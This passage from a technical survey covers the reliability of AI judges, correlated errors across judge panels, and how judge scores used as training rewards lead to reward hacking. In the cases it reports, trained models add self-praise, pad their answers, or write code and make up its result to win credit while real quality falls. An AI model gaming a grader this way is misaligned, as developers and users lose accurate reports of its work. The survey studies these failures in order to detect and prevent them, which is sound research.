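Most of the gain over plain averaging comes from fitting a single consistent ranking, and weighting the judges adds only about 0.01. On the summaries, the best judge, Gemma-2-9B, did about as well alone with the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula (0.504) as all eight judges did with BT-sigma (0.505). But someone without human labels wouldn't know that Gemma was the best judge, and BT-sigma doesn't require that knowledge.

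The estimated reliability mainly measures consistency. On the summaries, it correlated at 0.90 with how rarely a judge contradicted itself and at 0.72 with how well the judge agreed with people. A judge that always preferred the longer output would never contradict itself, so BT-sigma could give it a high weight. The researchers acknowledge that if most judges are consistent and share a bias, the bias will remain in the final ranking. They tested only short texts, and the method needs the judges' probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

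### When judges make the same mistakes

A panel can correct a judge only when the other judges are right. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested how often that happens, using 5,003 items from seven benchmarks with human labels. Each item consisted of a text and a criterion. The judges included JEV, the commercial model that also scored household agents in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, and three language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. JEV doesn't write out any reasoning, so it might make different mistakes from the language models.

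To check, the researchers took the 12 wrong answers that JEV was most confident about in each of seven datasets, 84 in total. Of the three language models' 252 verdicts on these items, 242 (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. To estimate how many would match without a shared cause, the researchers measured how often each model gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. They found that only 50.3% would be expected to match.

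The language models also repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors made by Decider, a Perplexity model similar to JEV, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of JEV's most confident errors.

The 96% comes from a sample that the researchers selected for JEV's high confidence, so it doesn't apply to errors in general. The language models repeated JEV's errors as a whole 19 to 34 points more often than expected in six datasets and nine points more often in the seventh. Some of these "errors" may also be reasonable readings. In the datasets with several human raters, the raters disagreed on 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors. But the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels in all seven datasets, which suggests that the judges share a way of reading the criteria that people don't.

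In one dataset of essays by language learners, people gave one of the top two grades in 36.3% of cases, while JEV and the three language models each did so in at most 4.2%. A vote among these judges would be just as severe. Shared severity matters less when choosing between two essays, because lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change their order. The study tested grades on single texts, the longest only 1,114 words, so it doesn't show how often judges would make the same wrong choice between two reports.

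Combining the judges didn't help much. A panel that took the median of their grades never did significantly better than its most accurate judge. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a system that accepts JEV's verdict when its confidence is high and otherwise uses a language model's. With the three cheaper models, this system's accuracy was at most 2.7 points higher than that of the best single judge, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold. The main benefit was lower cost, since the language models cost between 16 and 325 times as much as JEV.

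*LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result earlier, using panels of large models other than GPT-4o to judge answers in Korean. Adding judges improved accuracy slightly, but the panels still did worse than GPT-4o alone. The study also used the variance inflation factor to measure how well one judge's verdicts could be predicted from those of the others. This factor rose from 10 to 17 as the panel grew, meaning that the share of variation in a judge's verdicts explained by the other judges rose from about 90% to 94%. Part of that rise is automatic, because adding predictors always improves the fit, and high-quality judges should agree a good deal anyway.

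*LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared panels of language models with crowdworkers at finding the few bad outputs among many acceptable ones. The task was difficult for both, but the models did better overall, and panels did better than single models. Panels of frontier models agreed with developers' careful judgments more than panels of cheaper models did. Earlier research had favoured panels of cheaper models, but it used short factual questions, and its finding may not carry over to long, free-form text.

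A developer can find out whether a panel is worthwhile by having experts label a sample of pairs and looking only at those that the best judge gets wrong. If the other judges are mostly wrong on those pairs too, a majority vote will rarely correct the best judge's errors, and it may be better to spend the money on an expert's reference answer.

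## What judge errors do when the feedback is used for training

A biased judge can misrank reports on a leaderboard. When a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts, the model can also learn to write whatever the judge overrates. A weakness that appeared in a few outputs before training may then appear in nearly all of them.

### From verdict to training signal

One way to train on a judge's verdicts is to have it compare pairs of outputs, then train a reward model to predict its preferences, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. The model in training (the *policy*) then learns to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the policy to make the preferred output in each pair more likely and the other less likely.

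Many recent systems instead have a judge score new outputs during reinforcement learning. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several outputs for the same request, the judge scores them, and each output gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (the output's score − the group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes every token of an output more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Only score differences within the group matter, so a judge that scores every output two points too high does no harm.

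The score often comes from a rubric. For research reports, *DR Tulu* (2025) has a judge give each rubric item 0, 0.5 or 1. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) mixes the rubric score with simpler rewards:

reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × use of search

Comparisons can also supply the reward directly, as in *Writing-RL* (2025), which trains models for long-form writing.

### Random errors and learnable errors

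Suppose a judge passes or fails each report. It wrongly fails a sound report with probability m and wrongly passes a flawed one with probability f. If these errors are random, sound reports earn 1 − m on average and flawed ones earn f, so the difference between them is

J = 1 − m − f

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, uses J to describe how random errors weaken the training signal. If both error rates are 20%, J is 0.6 instead of 1. The policy still receives more reward for sound reports, so it learns to write them, but more slowly.

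Suppose another judge's only error is to pass any flawed report that ends by praising its own thoroughness. Before training, half of the reports are flawed, and 5% of the flawed reports and 5% of the sound ones end this way.

| | Judge with random errors | Judge fooled by self-praise |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 80% | 97.5% |
| Average reward, sound report without self-praise | 0.8 | 1 |
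| Average reward, flawed report without self-praise | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average reward, flawed report with self-praise | 0.2 | 1 |
| Accuracy if every report praises itself and half are still flawed | 80% | 50% |

The second judge is far more accurate at first, but a policy can earn full reward from it by adding one paragraph. Once every report has that paragraph, they all score 1, and the policy can't learn to write sound reports from identical scores.

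In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues produced both patterns by training small models on decimal arithmetic, where a program can compute the right answer. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format. When it accepted any output containing a chosen word, the damage depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". Models rewarded for "Certainly" added the word and mostly still did the arithmetic properly, while those rewarded for "python" wrote code and made up its result. A checker can cause such a collapse even if it rarely accepts a wrong answer at the start.

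Random errors can also do lasting harm. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, and 75.9% after training without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were flipped for 30% of questions.

Reward models tolerate random errors in preference labels fairly well, too. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model reached 80.4% on RewardBench after training with a quarter of its labels randomly corrupted, and 53.2% after training on entirely random labels. If a developer knows the share of flipped labels, ε, DPO can also correct for them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

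corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the given label − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on correct labels. But the formula assumes every label has the same chance of being flipped. If a judge makes most of its mistakes when the worse report is longer, the correction will leave much of the judge's preference for length in place.

### Adding a known bias

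An ordinary judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known bias to the reward:

training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if the output had a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, a certain layout, blessings and self-praise. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two kinds of task, instruction following and medical questions. In six of the eight combinations, the policy learned to produce the feature, and its training reward kept rising while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell. This is known as *reward hacking*. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to discover.

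Reward hacking began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478, and sooner when the feature was already more common in good outputs than in bad ones. A policy may therefore quickly learn to exploit a judge's preference for length or headings, since good reports are often long and have many headings.

Ordinary training raised the model's score on an instruction-following test from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, the model trained with the bonus scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 after ordinary training. An AI judge used for testing can therefore miss the damage, or even give the damaged model a higher score. However, the model trained with the bonus on medical questions did worse on both kinds of test.

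### Rising rewards and falling quality

Policies also exploit judges without a deliberately added bias. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the same answers to a separate set of questions.

For the eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the scores from both judges rose at first. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's continued to rise to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. A constant difference in strictness can't explain why one score fell while the other rose, though Claude may also be stricter.

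Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by leaving out a random set of criteria at every step, so the policy could not rely on satisfying the same ones each time. With about half the criteria left out, Claude's average science score over steps 400 to 600 was 57.4%, compared with 50.4% for ordinary training, but the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have worked better than either, though a developer would need the second judge to know when to stop.

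*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguished a judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. The researchers had a panel of three frontier models apply the same rubric as the training judge, and looked at the rubric items for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. When GPT-4o mini was the training judge, the share of these items that the panel unanimously rejected grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions. When the stronger GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

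The stronger judge still couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the medical questions when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual accuracy fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model's answers were much longer and contained more false claims.

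A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% penalised false or unwanted content. But all these verdicts come from AI judges. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts on individual rubric items. That check doesn't show that experts would also prefer the untrained model's answers overall.

### Stories and research reports

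Training on a judge's scores can produce improvements that people notice. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on requests for stories of up to 4,000 words, with Gemini 3 Flash scoring each story against a detailed rubric. Each group of outputs also included a human-written story as a high-scoring example. Two people then rated the models' writing without knowing which model had produced it. The trained model beat the original in 67.5% of comparisons (confidence interval 55% to 80%), counting ties as half a win.

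Gemini's comparisons suggest a larger gain. On another set of requests, they gave the trained model an Elo rating of 1419, compared with 1086 for the original and 1285 for the much larger Qwen3.5-27B. On the usual Elo scale, the trained model would beat the original 87% of the time and the larger model 68% of the time. The corresponding figures from the two people's ratings were 67.5% and 51.2%. Some of this difference may come from the different requests, or from the Elo ratings combining verdicts on separate qualities.

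Rajendhran and colleagues also had to correct the reward. Models that aimed only for the rubric's positive qualities wrote overwrought prose, so the rubric now penalises it. Shorter stories scored too high because they had fewer sentences for the judge to fault, so the reward now also takes length into account. Even after these changes, the two people found some of the writing heavy and noticed contradictory details.

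Other reward models encourage padding. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model trained with a reward model that outputs a single number wrote texts 45% longer than one trained with a generative reward model. Needless explanations and self-praise made up 22% of its text, compared with 4% of the other model's. The two models were also trained with different algorithms, so the type of reward model may not explain the whole difference.

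*LongWriter-Zero* (2025) tries to control length with a separate reward that penalises outputs for being too short or too long for the request. It scales its rewards for length, format and writing quality so that none dominates. But these rewards don't measure detailed factual accuracy, so a policy could invent details with little penalty.

Evidence on research reports is weaker. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found that a model trained with rubrics learned from human preferences wrote better reports than models trained with general human-written rubrics or rubrics written by GPT-5, but the scores come from DeepResearch Bench's AI judge. A limited literature search found no study in which experts compared reports written before and after this kind of training.

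### A separate reward for each segment

Even an accurate reward can reinforce poor parts of a long output, or discourage good ones, if it covers the whole output. If a report has an excellent chapter on tax and a poor one on costs, GRPO reinforces both chapters or discourages both. *SD-GRPO* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates an advantage for each segment by comparing it with the same segment of the other outputs. The table shows an invented example, in which the score for the whole output is the average of its two segments' scores.

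| Output | Segment scores | Advantage of the whole | Advantage of segment 1 | Advantage of segment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.3 | +1.2 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.1, 0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 | +1.2 |

When the whole output gets a single advantage, training makes A's poor second segment more likely and C's good second segment less likely. Giving each segment its own advantage avoids both mistakes.

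Kim and colleagues measure this misdirected credit as the average squared difference between the two kinds of advantage. It equals 2(1 − κ), where κ is the correlation between them. If an output has S independent segments whose scores vary equally, κ is 1/√S, so misdirected credit grows from 0.85 with three segments to 1.24 with seven.

They tested the method on vision-language models, using both GRPO and a variant of it.

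| Task | Measure | Gain over one reward for the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Describing three to seven images | similarity to a reference text | +0.012 to +0.043 |
| Answering four questions about charts, with written reasoning | share of exact answers | +1.0 to +3.2 points |
| The same, without written reasoning | share of exact answers | −1.7 to +1.9 points |

The gains on image descriptions generally grew with the number of images. The chart test has only 272 questions, so a one-point gain means fewer than three additional correct answers. For scientific figure captions, whose parts depend on one another, the best method averaged each segment's advantage with the whole caption's.

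The rewards in these experiments compare each segment with a reference answer, by similarity or exact match. The results therefore show how to assign credit within an output, but not whether an AI judge can score segments accurately. No output could be longer than about 1,260 tokens.

Using an AI judge for the segment scores could cause a new problem, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If three equally good segments happen to score 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, their advantages are again −1.2, 0 and +1.2. In a score for the whole output, a real difference in another segment would usually outweigh this noise.

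### Errors in written critiques

A judge can also write a critique, which a person or model then uses to revise the output. The critique may invent faults, miss real ones or dwell on trivial ones. Inventing faults lowers its precision, and missing them lowers its recall. These measures should also account for severity. If an output has nine misprints and a false conclusion, a critique that lists only the misprints has a precision of 100% and a recall of 90% but misses the only serious fault.

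In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

Critiques of long texts can be much worse. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Gemini's critiques of large batches of documents missed nearly every inserted error and invented others. Judges of long stories can miss faults, too. One human rater of the POLARIS stories complained of "logical incoherence" throughout a story about a hacker on a date, but the automatic judge gave it 15 out of 20 for coherence.

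To study how judges miss such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge credited a rubric item that the whole panel rejected, then had a model classify the judges' written explanations. The training judge accepted an answer that met only part of the requirement in 36.0% of cases, gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out in 34.6%, and accepted a related but different point in 29.4%. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both.

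A policy trained to satisfy a judge's critiques can also learn from faults the judge invented. If a judge keeps objecting to accurate but confident statements, the policy may learn to qualify everything it writes.

### Checks before training

A developer can test a judge on outputs from the model they plan to train, and count wrongly passed outputs separately from wrongly failed ones. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, this test would have identified GPT-4o mini as the weaker judge. Before training, it wrongly credited 10.3% of medical rubric items and 19.8% of science items, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

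A developer can also add padding, headings or a confident tone to some outputs without improving them, and see whether their scores rise. Tripathi and colleagues found that such changes reversed a judge's preference far more often when it compared outputs directly than when it scored them separately, so it also matters which format is used in training. To test written critiques, a developer can insert known faults in some texts and leave others sound, then check which faults the judge misses and which it invents.

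The rubric needs to be checked separately. If experts prefer different outputs when they use the rubric than when they don't, it probably leaves out something important. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for fixing such defects before training.

Before training, it also helps to have the model write many outputs for each request and ask experts to compare the one the judge scores highest with one chosen at random. If the highest-scoring outputs are no better, training the model to get higher scores is unlikely to improve its work.

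These tests can't cover outputs that the policy hasn't yet learned to write. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Developers therefore also need a different judge, and preferably some people, to assess outputs at regular intervals during training.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less likely the policy would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.
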